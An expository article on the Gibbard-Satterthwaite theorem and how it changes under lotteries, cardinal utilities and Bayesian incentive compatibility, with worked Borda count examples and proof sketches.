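# The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem under Bayesian incentive compatibility and expected payoffs

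## Rankings, utilities, beliefs and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a single decision. It applies to elections, committee votes and any other procedure in which each voter submits a ranking of the options and a fixed rule picks the winner. According to the theorem, if three or more options can win, a rule that never gives any voter a reason to lie about his ranking must be a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets his favourite.

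The theorem represents each voter only by a ranking of the alternatives. Economists who study voting often also assume that voters care about some differences more than others, take risks into account, and have some idea of how everyone else will vote. Such a voter may do best on average by voting honestly, even if lying would occasionally get him a better result. How much of the theorem still holds when honesty only has to be best on average depends a good deal on the exact definitions.

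### Rules and manipulation

In a vote over a finite set of alternatives, each voter has a strict ranking of them, from best to worst without ties. Three alternatives allow six such rankings, and four allow twenty-four. A profile lists one ranking for each voter. A rule, or social choice function, assigns one alternative to every profile. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, contrasts this with the economist Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem, which is about procedures that produce a complete collective ranking. Often a group needs only a winner.

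With two voters and three alternatives, there are 36 profiles. A rule may assign any of the three alternatives to each profile, so there are 3^36 rules, or about 150 quadrillion. Most of them are unreasonable. One modest requirement is that a rule be unanimous, meaning that it picks an alternative whenever every voter ranks it first.

Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, says a voter can manipulate a rule at a profile if, by submitting a different ranking while the others' rankings stay fixed, he obtains an alternative that his true ranking places above the one he would otherwise get. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can manipulate it at any profile, whether or not the other ballots are honest. Game theorists also call such a rule dominant-strategy incentive compatible, because truth-telling is then a dominant strategy, one that serves the voter at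 least as well as any other whatever the rest do. "Manipulation" need not imply wrongdoing. The handbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses it as a technical term for strategic misreporting.

Shah gives two examples of strategyproof rules in lecture slides for a computer science course at the University of Toronto. A constant rule picks the same winner whatever the ballots, so no voter gains by misreporting. A dictatorship picks one fixed voter's favourite alternative, so that voter cannot do better by lying and nobody else can change the outcome.

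### The theorem

The exact statement is this:

> Suppose that a rule picks exactly one alternative, without using chance, at every profile of strict rankings, and that at least three alternatives each win at some profile. Then the rule is strategyproof if and only if there is a voter whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

When every alternative can win, the last clause describes an ordinary dictatorship. So in the example with two voters and three alternatives, exactly two of the 150 million billion rules are strategyproof and allow all three alternatives to win. These are the dictatorships of voter 1 and voter 2.

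*A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) assumes that the rule is onto (surjective), meaning that every alternative wins at some profile, while Ninjbat instead assumes unanimity, meaning that an alternative wins whenever everyone ranks it first. These side conditions are equivalent for strategyproof rules. A unanimous rule is onto because any alternative wins when everyone ranks it first. Conversely, suppose that a rule is onto but not unanimous. Then some alternative x loses at a profile C in which everyone ranks it first, but wins at another profile D. If we replace the voters' rankings in C with those in D one at a time, the winner changes to x at some step. If the voter whose ranking changed at that step truly has the ranking he submitted in C, x is his favourite, and he gains by submitting his ranking from D instead. The rule is therefore not strategyproof.

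The theorem's other conditions matter too. With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof and has no dictator. If some rankings cannot occur, other rules may become strategyproof. For example, when the alternatives lie on a line and each voter prefers those closer to their own ideal point, a rule that picks the median ideal point is strategyproof. The theorem also does not cover rules that may draw lots.

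The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured the result in 1961. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed the conjecture for all significant voting systems without chance by proving a more general theorem about what he called game forms. A game form consists of the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, with no utilities attached. The moves need not be rankings; they could be grades or ticks on a list. Gibbard proved that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant pure strategy whatever their utilities. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the voting theorem independently in his 1973 doctoral thesis and published it in *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975). According to Eichinger (2009), in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite*, he had read Gibbard's proof by the time he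 wrote the article.

### A manipulation of the Borda count

The Borda count is named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda. With three alternatives, each ballot gives 1 point to the top alternative, 1/2 to the middle one and 0 to the bottom one, and the highest total wins. The rule has no dictator, so by the theorem some voter must be able to manipulate it. Borda knew that voters could manipulate his rule, and Shah's slides quote him as telling critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

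Let voter 1 rank a over b over c, and let voter 2 rank c over b over a. If both vote honestly, each alternative gets 1 point, so the rule needs a way to break ties. Suppose it breaks them alphabetically. Then a wins, which is the worst result for voter 2. If he instead reports b over c over a, b wins with 1 1/2 points against 1 for a. He prefers b to a, so his ranking alone is enough to show that he gains by lying.

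Alphabetical order is an arbitrary way to favour a, and a fairer rule would break ties by drawing lots with equal chances. Honest ballots now give each alternative a one-third chance of winning. If voter 1 instead reports b over a over c, b wins outright with 1 1/2 points, against 1 for c and 1/2 for a. His ranking puts b in the middle, but it does not show whether he prefers b for certain to an even draw among all three alternatives. To decide whether he gains from the false report, he needs a way to compare lotteries.

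### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery over alternatives gives each one a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. A utility function gives each alternative a number. A lottery's expected utility, also called the voter's expected payoff, is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by the probability of its alternative. Economists justify evaluating risk this way with a representation theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states the general result that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms of consistency, then there is a utility function such that the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility.

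The same theorem fixes the utility function only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change the preferences they represent. If every utility u becomes αu + β, with α greater than 0, the expected utility of every lottery changes from E to αE + β, because the probabilities add up to 1. The ranking of lotteries therefore stays the same. Temperature scales likewise have an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary size of degree.

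One can therefore set the utility of each voter's best alternative to 1 and that of his worst to 0. For example, utilities of 10, 7 and 2 become 1, 5/8 and 0, and the voter's choices do not change. With three alternatives, only the middle utility, written u here, can still vary. A voter with u = 5/8 is indifferent between getting his middle alternative for certain and a lottery that gives him his favourite with probability 5/8 and his worst alternative otherwise.

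Voter 1 can now work out what each of his six possible ballots is worth to him, given that voter 2 reports c over b over a and the rule breaks ties evenly:

| Voter 1's report | Points for a, b, c | Result | Voter 1's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b over c (the truth) | 1, 1, 1 | a, b or c, one third each | (1 + u)/3 |
| a over c over b | 1, 1/2, 3/2 | c | 0 |
| b over a over c | 1/2, 3/2, 1 | b | u |
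| b over c over a | 0, 3/2, 3/2 | b or c, one half each | u/2 |
| c over a over b | 1/2, 1/2, 2 | c | 0 |
| c over b over a | 0, 1, 2 | c | 0 |

Only the report b over a over c can give a higher expected payoff than the truth, and it does so when u > (1 + u)/3, that is, when u > 1/2. Lying raises a voter's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.8 if u = 0.8, but lowers it from 0.4 to 0.2 if u = 0.2. So two voters with the same ranking can have opposite incentives at the same profile.

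Although the Borda count assigns points, it is an ordinal rule because the points depend only on each voter's ranking. A cardinal rule may also use the strength of preferences, so it could treat ballots with u = 0.8 and u = 0.2 differently even though their rankings agree. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, study cardinal rules in which every voter reports a number for every alternative and the outcome may be a lottery.

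Setting every voter's best alternative at 1 and worst at 0 does not make utilities comparable between voters. The normalized utilities represent each voter's attitude to risk, but not whether the election matters more to one voter than to another. Kikuchi and Koriyama's model does not use this normalization. A voter's payoffs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so his favourite alternative may be worth 0.9 or 0.3 to him.

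### Types, priors and the three stages

In the table, voter 1 knows voter 2's ballot. In a real election he would have to guess it, and his guess would depend on what he thinks voter 2 believes about him, and so on without end. John Harsanyi identified this regress as the main obstacle to a theory of games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), he removed it with a device that economists still use.

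Harsanyi supposed that a lottery before the game assigns each player a type, which sums up what the player privately knows. In a voting problem, a voter's type is his ranking of the alternatives in the ordinal setting and his utility function in the cardinal one. All players know the probabilities of this lottery, which he called the basic probability distribution and later writers call the prior. Each player sees only his own type and forms beliefs about the others' types by conditioning the prior on it. If the prior is independent, a voter learns nothing about the others' types from his own. If it is correlated, a voter who likes an alternative may have reason to think that others like it too, which Kikuchi and Koriyama regard as common in voting.

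Beliefs add a second source of probability to the rule's own random draws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility works equally well with objective chances and degrees of belief, so a voter can average over a coin toss and his uncertainty about other people in a single sum.

The initial lottery divides time into three stages. Ex ante, a voter does not yet know his own type. At the interim stage, he knows only his own type. Ex post, all types are known. The Borda count with ties broken evenly illustrates the difference. Suppose that voter 1 always ranks a over b over c, and that his u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Voter 2 ranks either a over b over c or c over b over a, with equal probability and independently of u. Both voters report honestly, and u turns out to be 0.8.

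- Ex post, voter 1's expected payoff is 1 if voter 2 shares his ranking, because a wins, and 0.6 if voter 2 has the opposite ranking, because of the three-way tie.
- At the interim stage he averages these two figures and expects 0.8.
- Ex ante he must average over his own u as well, and expects 0.75.

Harsanyi called the last two quantities the conditional and the unconditional payoff expectation. He observed that a player always acts on the conditional one, because he knows his type when he chooses. He also showed that a strategy that maximises the unconditional expectation maximises the conditional one for every type, except perhaps for a set of types with probability zero. So for questions about honesty, it makes practically no difference whether a voter plans his ballot before or after he learns his type.

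Whether a rule is efficient can depend on the stage at which one measures welfare. A change of rule that every voter would welcome before learning his type may look bad to some afterwards. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six concepts of efficiency, according to the stage at which one measures welfare and whether one takes the need for honest reports into account.

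### Three changes to the theorem's setting

The move from Gibbard and Satterthwaite's voters to Harsanyi's involves three separate changes.

- **Utilities for rankings.** A voter has a number for each alternative, and the rule may ask for these numbers.
- **Lotteries for certain outcomes.** The rule may answer a profile with probabilities instead of a single winner.
- **The average case for every case.** Honesty has to be best given the voter's beliefs at the interim stage, when the others are honest too, and a lie that would pay at some particular profile no longer disqualifies the rule. This is the idea of Bayesian incentive compatibility.

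Authors often make all three changes at once, which hides how much each one contributes. The Borda example with evenly broken ties already has utilities and lotteries, yet voter 1 still gains by lying at the profile in the table. One has to test each change alone before testing them in combination.

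## Why utilities and lotteries alone do not escape the theorem

If no voter may ever gain by lying, whatever the others report, then asking for utilities on ballots or choosing by lottery achieves little. Deterministic rules remain dictatorships even when ballots report utilities, and lotteries mostly just let the group draw its dictator at random. The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows where the difficulty comes from, and for two voters it is short enough to give in full.

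### The option set

Once voter 1 has submitted a ranking, the alternatives that voter 2 can make win by varying his own ballot form his option set. Under the Borda count with alphabetical tie-breaking, for example, if voter 1 reports a over b over c, voter 2's option set is {a, b}. He can make b win by reporting b over c over a, but c can at best tie with a, and a wins ties. Sen (2001), in *Another direct proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite Theorem*, credits the option-set technique to Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg.

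Take a unanimous and strategyproof rule for two voters and at least three alternatives. (F) marks each step that compares two outcomes while holding the other voter's report fixed.

1. Voter 2 always gets the alternative that he ranks highest in his option set. If he could reach a better one, he would submit the ranking that reaches it (F).
2. The option set always contains voter 1's favourite, because voter 2 can rank it first as well and the rule is unanimous.
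3. The option set contains either voter 1's favourite alone or every alternative. Suppose instead that a ranking R puts a first and leaves an option set with b in it but not c. Let R' be a ranking with a first and c second, and let voter 2 rank c first and b second. If voter 1 submits R, b wins by step 1. If he submits R', the winner must be a or c, since a voter 1 who truly has the ranking R' could get c by ranking it first (F). It cannot be a, because a voter 1 with the true ranking R would then submit R' and get a instead of b (F). So c wins, which means that R' leaves c in the option set. Now let voter 2 rank c first and a second. By step 1, c wins if voter 1 submits R' and a wins if he submits R. A voter 1 whose true ranking is R' therefore gains by submitting R (F), which contradicts strategyproofness.
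4. Call a ranking of voter 1 closed if it leaves only his favourite in the option set, and open if it leaves everything. Suppose that some ranking with a first is closed. Then every ranking that does not put a last is closed too. If one of them were open, voter 2 could make voter 1's worst alternative win by ranking it first, and voter 1 would do better to submit the closed ranking and get a (F). With three or more alternatives, some ranking puts another alternative d first and a second, so this ranking is closed. By the same argument, every ranking that does not put d last is closed. No ranking puts both a and d last, so all rankings are closed and voter 1 is a dictator.
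5. If no ranking is closed, they are all open, and voter 2 always gets his favourite. Then voter 2 is the dictator.

Each of the five marked comparisons is between two alternatives that would be chosen with certainty, so it depends only on the voter's ranking and not on their utilities or beliefs. In each case, the voter gains by lying against one particular ballot. If a lie disqualifies a rule only when it raises the voter's expected utility, none of the five steps holds as written.

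With only two alternatives, step 4 fails because a ranking that puts d first must put a last. Under the rule that picks a unless both voters prefer b, voter 1's ranking with a first is closed, the one with b first is open, and neither voter is a dictator.

### More than two voters

Sen extends the result by induction on the number of voters. Given a rule for three or more voters, he makes voters 1 and 2 submit the same ballot, which produces a rule with one voter fewer. This smaller rule is still unanimous and strategyproof. It is strategyproof because the merged pair can switch from an honest to a dishonest ballot one voter at a time, and neither switch can improve the result for someone with the honest ranking. By the induction hypothesis, the smaller rule has a dictator.

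If the dictator is one of the other voters, he is also a dictator of the original rule. If it is the merged pair, then for any fixed ballots of the other voters, voters 1 and 2 face a unanimous, strategyproof rule for two people, so one of them dictates. The same one must dictate whatever the other ballots are. Otherwise some voter j could transfer the power from voter 1 to voter 2 by changing his ballot, and he would gain by misreporting whenever he preferred voter 2's favourite to voter 1's. As Sen points out, the induction has to start from two voters rather than the trivial case of one, because this step uses the two-voter result. Svensson and Reffgen (2014), in *The proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem revisited*, also prove the two-voter case first and then use induction.

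Sen's proof works whenever, for any two alternatives x and y, some voter could rank x first and y second. With four alternatives, 12 suitably chosen rankings out of the 24 are enough. The condition also explains why the median rule escapes the theorem. When a, b and c lie on a line in that order, nobody ranks a first and c second.

### Reporting utilities when outcomes are certain

Even if voters report utilities, a strategyproof rule that picks a single alternative without a lottery must ignore the information that utilities add to rankings. Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues (2016) show this in a footnote to *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*.

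Suppose that a voter ranks a over b over c. With the other ballots fixed, he gets a if he reports that b is worth 0.8 to him, and b if he reports that it is worth 0.2. He prefers a in either case, so he will report 0.8 even when the true value is 0.2. The same argument works for any two utility functions that have the same strict ranking but lead to different winners, since the voter will always report the one whose winner he ranks higher. A strategyproof rule must therefore choose the same winner for both, so it depends only on rankings and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to it.

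Ballots that ask for scores or ticks instead of rankings do not help either, because Gibbard's 1973 theorem on game forms covers them. He calls a game form straightforward if every voter has a dominant strategy for every ranking they might have.

If a straightforward game form has at least three possible outcomes, then one voter has, for each of those outcomes, a move that brings it about whatever the others do.

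The theorem follows from the result about rankings. For each voter i and each ranking Pi, let σi(Pi) be a dominant move. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, writes the resulting rule as v(P1, …, Pn) = g(σ1(P1), …, σn(Pn)), where g is the game form. The rule v is strategyproof because a false ranking can only change the voter's move in g, and no move gives the voter a better outcome than a dominant one.

Every outcome x of g can also win under v. Start from moves that produce x, and replace them one voter at a time with dominant moves for a ranking that has x first. Each replacement gives the voter something at least as good as x, which can only be x. Since g has at least three outcomes, v does too, and therefore has a dictator. Suppose the dictator ranks x first and everyone else ranks it last. Then x wins, and it still wins if the others switch to any other moves one at a time, because any other outcome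 would reward a voter for abandoning a dominant move. The dictator can therefore force x in the game form itself.

Under approval voting, each voter approves as many alternatives as he likes, and the one with the most approvals wins. No voter can force a result, so by the theorem some voter must lack a dominant ballot. Take three voters, alphabetical tie-breaking, and a voter who ranks a over b over c. If one of the other voters approves b and c and the other approves all three, he can elect a by approving a alone. If one approves only c and the other approves b and c, approving a alone elects c, while approving a and b elects b. His best ballot depends on how the others vote, so knowing exactly how much he likes b would not tell him which ballot to cast.

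### Rankings with lotteries

Utilities don't help in these arguments because voters compare only outcomes that are certain, so we next consider rules that assign a lottery to each profile of rankings. The definition of strategyproofness then has to cover expected payoffs. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) defines a rule as strategyproof if no voter can raise his expected payoff by submitting a false ranking, for any utility function that agrees with his true ranking.

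The same condition can be stated without utilities. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for each k, it gives at least as much probability to the voter's k best alternatives. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) notes that this holds exactly when the first lottery has at least as high an expected payoff as the second for every utility function that agrees with the voter's ranking. So the honest lottery must dominate every lottery the voter could get by lying. The Borda count with evenly broken ties fails this test. When the two voters have opposite rankings, honesty gives voter 1 only a two-thirds chance of getting one of his two best alternatives, while lying gets him b, which is one of those two, for certain.

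Some lottery rules do pass. Gibbard gives these examples:

- Put all the ballots in a hat, draw one, and pick its first-ranked alternative.
- Put the names of the alternatives in a hat, draw two, and decide between them by majority vote.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, every strategyproof rule that uses only voters' rankings is a probability mixture of unilateral and duple rules. A unilateral rule depends on only one fixed voter's ballot, and a duple rule allows only two fixed alternatives to win.

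Gibbard's proof starts by showing that a rule is strategyproof exactly when swapping two neighbouring alternatives on a ballot changes only their probabilities and never lowers the probability of the one that moves up. Suppose that swapping a and b on the ballot a over b over c reduced the chance of c. A voter who values a and b almost equally would care mainly about avoiding c, so he would make the swap even though he prefers a. This happens in the Borda example, where the false ballot b over a over c cuts the chance of c from one third to zero.

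The problem disappears if the Borda count's points serve as lottery tickets, rather than electing the alternative with the most points. When the rankings are a over b over c and c over b over a, each alternative again has a one-third chance. If voter 1 swaps a and b on his ballot, the chances become 1/6 for a, 1/2 for b and still 1/3 for c. His expected payoff falls from 1/3 + u/3 to 1/6 + u/2, a loss of (1 − u)/6. Gibbard mentions that Richard Zeckhauser had described similar schemes, in which a voter gets more ballots for his first choice than for his second. Such schemes are mixtures of unilateral rules. The Borda lottery, for example, gives the same chances as drawing a voter at random and then picking his first choice with probability 2/3 and his second with probability 1/3.

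To get from swaps to the full theorem, Gibbard splits the effect of each swap into two parts. The parts that depend only on the voter's own ballot make up the unilateral rules in the mixture, and the parts that depend only on how all the voters rank the two swapped alternatives against each other make up the duple rules.

### Efficiency and random dictatorship

A drawback of lottery tickets is that b still wins a third of the time when both voters rank a over b over c. A rule is ex post Pareto efficient if it gives no probability to an alternative that everyone ranks below some other alternative. Gibbard proves, in a corollary he credits to Hugo Sonnenschein, that with at least three alternatives a strategyproof and ex post efficient rule must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule draws one voter with fixed probabilities and picks that voter's favourite.

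A duple rule for x and y picks one of them even when every voter ranks z first, so it cannot be part of the mixture. A unilateral rule uses only one voter's ballot, and the other voters might share his preferences, so it must pick his favourite. Unanimity would be enough here in place of ex post efficiency.

Random dictatorship can still be wasteful. Suppose voter 1 ranks a over b over c, voter 2 ranks c over b over a, and each has utility 1 for their first choice, 0.6 for b and 0 for their last choice. If each has a half chance of being drawn, each expects 0.5, so both would prefer b for certain. More generally, if voter 1 is drawn with probability α, both prefer b for certain whenever it is worth more than α to voter 1 and more than 1 − α to voter 2. Gibbard calls a lottery Pareto optimal ex ante if no other lottery is better for everyone, given their utilities. He proves that a strategyproof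 rule that always produces such lotteries must be an ordinary dictatorship. His "ex ante" refers to the time before the lottery draw, when the voters already know their types. It therefore differs from Harsanyi's ex ante stage, which matters for efficiency under Bayesian incentive compatibility.

These results assume that nobody is indifferent between two alternatives. Gibbard gives an exception to his main theorem when ballots may contain ties. It is a serial dictatorship in which the dictator picks his favourites and, if there are several, a "prime henchman" chooses among them. This rule is strategyproof, but it is not a mixture of unilateral and duple rules. Gibbard does not think the exception helps much, because the rule must still coincide with such a mixture whenever nobody is indifferent.

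Ties in voters' rankings also make it harder to keep the good properties of random dictatorship. The usual extension draws an order of the voters at random and lets each in turn narrow the remaining alternatives to those he likes best. Brandl and colleagues describe a profile with four voters and four alternatives where this gives a and b probability 5/12 each and c and d 1/12 each, although every voter would be better off with an even draw between a and b. They prove that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no extension of the uniform random dictatorship treats all voters alike and all alternatives alike, avoids such outcomes and prevents manipulation, even in a weaker sense than Gibbard's.

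### Utilities and lotteries together

The wasteful example suggests using a cardinal rule. A rule that uses rankings makes the same choice whether the voters value the compromise b at 0.6 or 0.2, but a cardinal rule could choose b only when both report valuing it highly. The footnote about certain outcomes does not exclude this. Ehlers and colleagues give an example in which a voter who ranks a over b over c gets a lottery with chances 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 if u is below one half, and one with chances 0, 3/4 and 1/4 if u is above it. He has no reason to lie about u because he always gets the lottery he prefers. Strategyproof lottery rules can therefore respond to strength of preference by offering voters menus of lotteries. But this rule gives c a positive chance even if everyone ranks it last.

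Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, had extended his mixture theorem to game forms in which each player has finitely many moves. That covers score ballots with a fixed list of grades, but not reports of arbitrary utilities. Aanund Hylland of the University of Oslo closed the gap in an unpublished paper of 1980. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2007), in *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, state a version of his theorem under these conditions:

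- There are at least three alternatives, and the rule may give any lottery over them.
- Voters report utility functions, with the best alternative at 1 and the worst at 0. Each voter has exactly one favourite but may be indifferent between other alternatives. Every utility function of this kind is possible.
- Voters maximise expected utility, and no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.
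- The rule is unanimous.

Under these conditions the rule must be a random dictatorship, which uses the reported utilities only to identify each voter's favourite. Hylland also allowed voters to have several favourites. The rule must then be a weak random dictatorship, in which each voter has a fixed probability that the rule may divide among his favourites. Dutta and colleagues note that some rules of this form are not strategyproof.

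The argument relies mainly on unanimity and on voters who are almost indifferent. Suppose voter 1's favourite is a, while voter 2 values c at 1 and a at 1 − η, for a very small η. By unanimity, voter 2 can get a for certain by pretending that it is his favourite, so a strategyproof rule must give him at least 1 − η when he reports honestly. As η shrinks to zero, the rule has to give nearly all the probability to a and c, and almost none to a compromise that he values clearly less. Strategyproofness then extends this restriction to voters who are not close to indifferent.

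Dutta and colleagues tested how much depends on such voters by supposing that two different utilities always differ by at least η. They construct a rule for two voters and three alternatives that usually picks one of the two voters' favourites with equal probability. If the voters have opposite rankings and both value the middle alternative at 0.5 or more, the rule gives that alternative a probability of up to η/(1 + η). With η = 0.1, so that no voter can value a second choice above 0.9, this probability is at most 1/11. A larger probability would give some voters who like the compromise best a reason to pretend that it is only their second choice. The rule is strategyproof and unanimous without being a random dictatorship, but the improvement is small and disappears as η goes to zero.

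Dutta, Peters and Sen (2008), in a correction to *Strategy-proof cardinal decision schemes*, acknowledge that John Hegeman of Stanford University found a mistake in the two-voter case of their proof of the main theorem. At one point the proof lets both voters approach indifference and assumes that it does not matter which of them does so first. This exchanges two limits, which needs a justification such as continuity. The correction proves one of the two inequalities needed, but proves the other only under an additional assumption, such as that an alternative all voters rank last gets no probability. Dutta, Peters and Sen could not show that any of the assumptions they list is redundant.

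The mistake affects this proof, not Hylland's theorem. According to the original 2007 paper, Hylland and Shasikanta Nandeibam took a different route. Both consider cases in which one group of voters favours x, everyone else favours y, and no other alternative is Pareto optimal. They show that the probability of x depends only on which voters favour it, and that the probabilities for separate groups add up, so each voter has a fixed weight. Nandeibam published his work as *The structure of decision schemes with cardinal preferences* (2013). However, the 2007 paper also contains a theorem that strategyproof rules must approach random dictatorship as η goes to zero, and the proof of that theorem relies on the faulty one. The example with the small probability for the compromise does not depend on the faulty proof.

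Rules that draw a set of alternatives instead of a single one do not escape the theorem either. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (2026) shows that the only unanimous and strategyproof rules of this kind are again random dictatorships, which always draw a set with one member.

### The value of a random dictator

A random dictator is an improvement on a fixed one. If all voters have the same chance of being drawn, the rule is anonymous, meaning that it treats them all alike, and an alternative's probability of winning equals its share of first places. Nobody can gain by lying, since a voter's ballot only matters if he is drawn, and then he gets whatever he ranked first. The rule never picks an alternative that everyone ranks below another. With strict rankings, it is also the only rule that is strategyproof, unanimous and anonymous,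 as Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

But random dictatorship uses only each voter's first choice. Dutta and colleagues imagine 1,000 voters and 1,001 alternatives, where every voter has a different favourite and all of them rank the remaining alternative second. Almost any other method would choose this alternative, but random dictatorship gives it no chance. Random dictatorship can also be indecisive when the group is nearly unanimous. If 99 of 100 voters want a and one wants z, z still wins with probability 1/100, even if everyone else ranks it last. Lederer cites work by Jean-Pierre Benoît which implies that every strategyproof lottery rule based on rankings can choose an alternative that all voters but one rank last.

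Lederer asks which rules are possible if honesty has to be optimal only for some utility functions. One of his rules picks an alternative for certain when all but at most k voters rank it first, and otherwise acts as a uniform random dictatorship. Suppose there are three alternatives, and each voter's favourite is worth 1 to him and his last choice 0. Then no voter whose second choice is worth at most 1/(k + 1) can gain by lying. For k = 1, the rule can ignore a single dissenter without giving anyone a reason to lie, as long as all voters prefer their favourites strongly enough to value their second choices at no more than one half.

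The limit again comes from voters close to indifference. Suppose the rule must also keep voters with u = 0.96 honest and never pick an alternative that everyone ranks below another. Then, by another of Lederer's results, it cannot guarantee more than a 70 per cent chance to an alternative that 60 of 100 voters rank first.

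## Bayesian incentive compatibility: judging a report by its average result

Under a strategyproof rule, even a voter who knows how everyone else will vote cannot gain by misreporting. Most voters have only beliefs about the other ballots, so they must judge a report by its average result. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey of the work behind that year's Nobel prize in economics, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and similar negative results led economists to move from dominant strategies to the weaker requirement of Bayesian incentive compatibility.

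### The definition

Suppose that a voter submits a report V while all the others report their types truthfully. His interim probabilities, written q(V), are the chances of each alternative, averaged over the others' possible types and over any lots that the rule draws. If U lists his true utilities, his expected payoff from the report is U · q(V), which means that he multiplies each alternative's utility by its interim probability and adds up the results. A rule is Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC) if the following holds for each voter:

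> U · q(U) ≥ U · q(V) for every type U and every false report V.

d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, stated the condition in 1979 for groups whose members can also pay one another. Kim (2013), in *Ordinal versus Cardinal Voting Rules*, uses it for voting without payments. If the prior is correlated, a voter's interim probabilities depend on his true type as well as his report. Kikuchi and Koriyama define BIC in this more general way. The examples below assume an independent prior, under which only the report matters.

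Strategyproofness puts the same comparison in a different place. Let W be a profile of the other voters' reports, and let f(V, W) be the lottery that the rule assigns when our voter reports V. A strategyproof rule satisfies

> U · f(U, W) ≥ U · f(V, W) for every type U, every false report V and every profile W.

Strategyproofness therefore requires one inequality for each pair of reports and each profile of the others' reports. BIC averages over those profiles, so it requires only one inequality per pair. With three alternatives, there are 30 pairs of a true and a false ranking. For an ordinal rule and voters with given utilities, BIC thus imposes 30 inequalities for each voter, however many voters there are. Strategyproofness imposes 180 for each voter with two voters and about 302 million with ten.

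An average of true inequalities is true, so every strategyproof rule is BIC whatever the prior. The converse fails because the averaged inequality can hold even when some of the individual inequalities do not.

BIC also assumes that the other voters are honest, but without the averaging, this assumption doesn't make the condition weaker than strategyproofness. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet consider participants in "complete ignorance", who attach no probabilities to the others' types. For them, honesty has to be best against every profile of honest reports. Since the others could have any types, their honest reports could be any reports at all, so the requirement is the same as strategyproofness. The two conditions can differ if a participant's payoff depends on the others' types as well as his own, which Brown University's lecture notes *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025)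 allow. They don't differ for a voter who cares only about which alternative wins and already knows how much he likes each one.

### The Borda count when all rankings are equally likely

Kim works through an example with two voters, three alternatives and the Borda count, with ties broken at random with equal probability. Voter 1 ranks a over b over c, with utilities of 1, u and 0, and considers voter 2's six possible rankings equally likely. The table compares his honest ballot with the false ballot b over a over c.

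| Voter 2's ballot | Result if voter 1 is honest | Result if voter 1 lies | Payoff from honesty minus payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b over c | a | a or b, one half each | (1 − u)/2 |
| a over c over b | a | a | 0 |
| b over a over c | a or b, one half each | b | (1 − u)/2 |
| b over c over a | b | b | 0 |
| c over a over b | a | a, b or c, one third each | (2 − u)/3 |
| c over b over a | a, b or c, one third each | b | (1 − 2u)/3 |

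If voter 1 is honest, the interim probability of a is the average of its six chances in the second column, (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 0 + 1 + 1/3)/6 = 23/36. The same calculation gives 11/36 for b and 2/36 for c. If voter 1 lies, a gets 11/36, b gets 23/36 and c still gets 2/36.

Honesty therefore gives an expected payoff of 23/36 + 11u/36, and lying gives 11/36 + 23u/36. The difference is (1 − u)/3, which is positive for every u below 1. Lying still helps in the last row of the table whenever u exceeds 1/2. For a voter with u = 0.8, it gains 0.2 there, but it loses 0.4 if voter 2 reports c over a over b, and 0.1 in each of two other rows. Since he cannot tell which row he is in, he cannot lie only when it helps.

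The result does not depend on the exact value of u. *Ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility in random assignment model* (2020), which studies allocating objects rather than voting, calls a rule ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible (OBIC) if the interim probabilities from honesty first-order stochastically dominate those from any false report. This amounts to BIC for every utility function that agrees with the voter's ranking. In the example, the voter's favourite wins with probability 23/36 under the honest ballot and 11/36 under the false one, and both ballots give a 34/36 chance of one of the voter's top two candidates.

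Kim uses symmetry to explain why honest voting is optimal. When all rankings are equally likely, each alternative has the same chance of receiving any given number of points from voter 2. Voter 1 adds 1 point to one alternative and 1/2 to another, making the first the most likely winner and the second the next most likely. Changing his ballot only reassigns the three winning probabilities, 23/36, 11/36 and 2/36, among the alternatives. He can do no better than to give the largest probability to the alternative he likes most and the smallest to the one he likes least, as his honest ballot does. The same reasoning applies to any number of voters.

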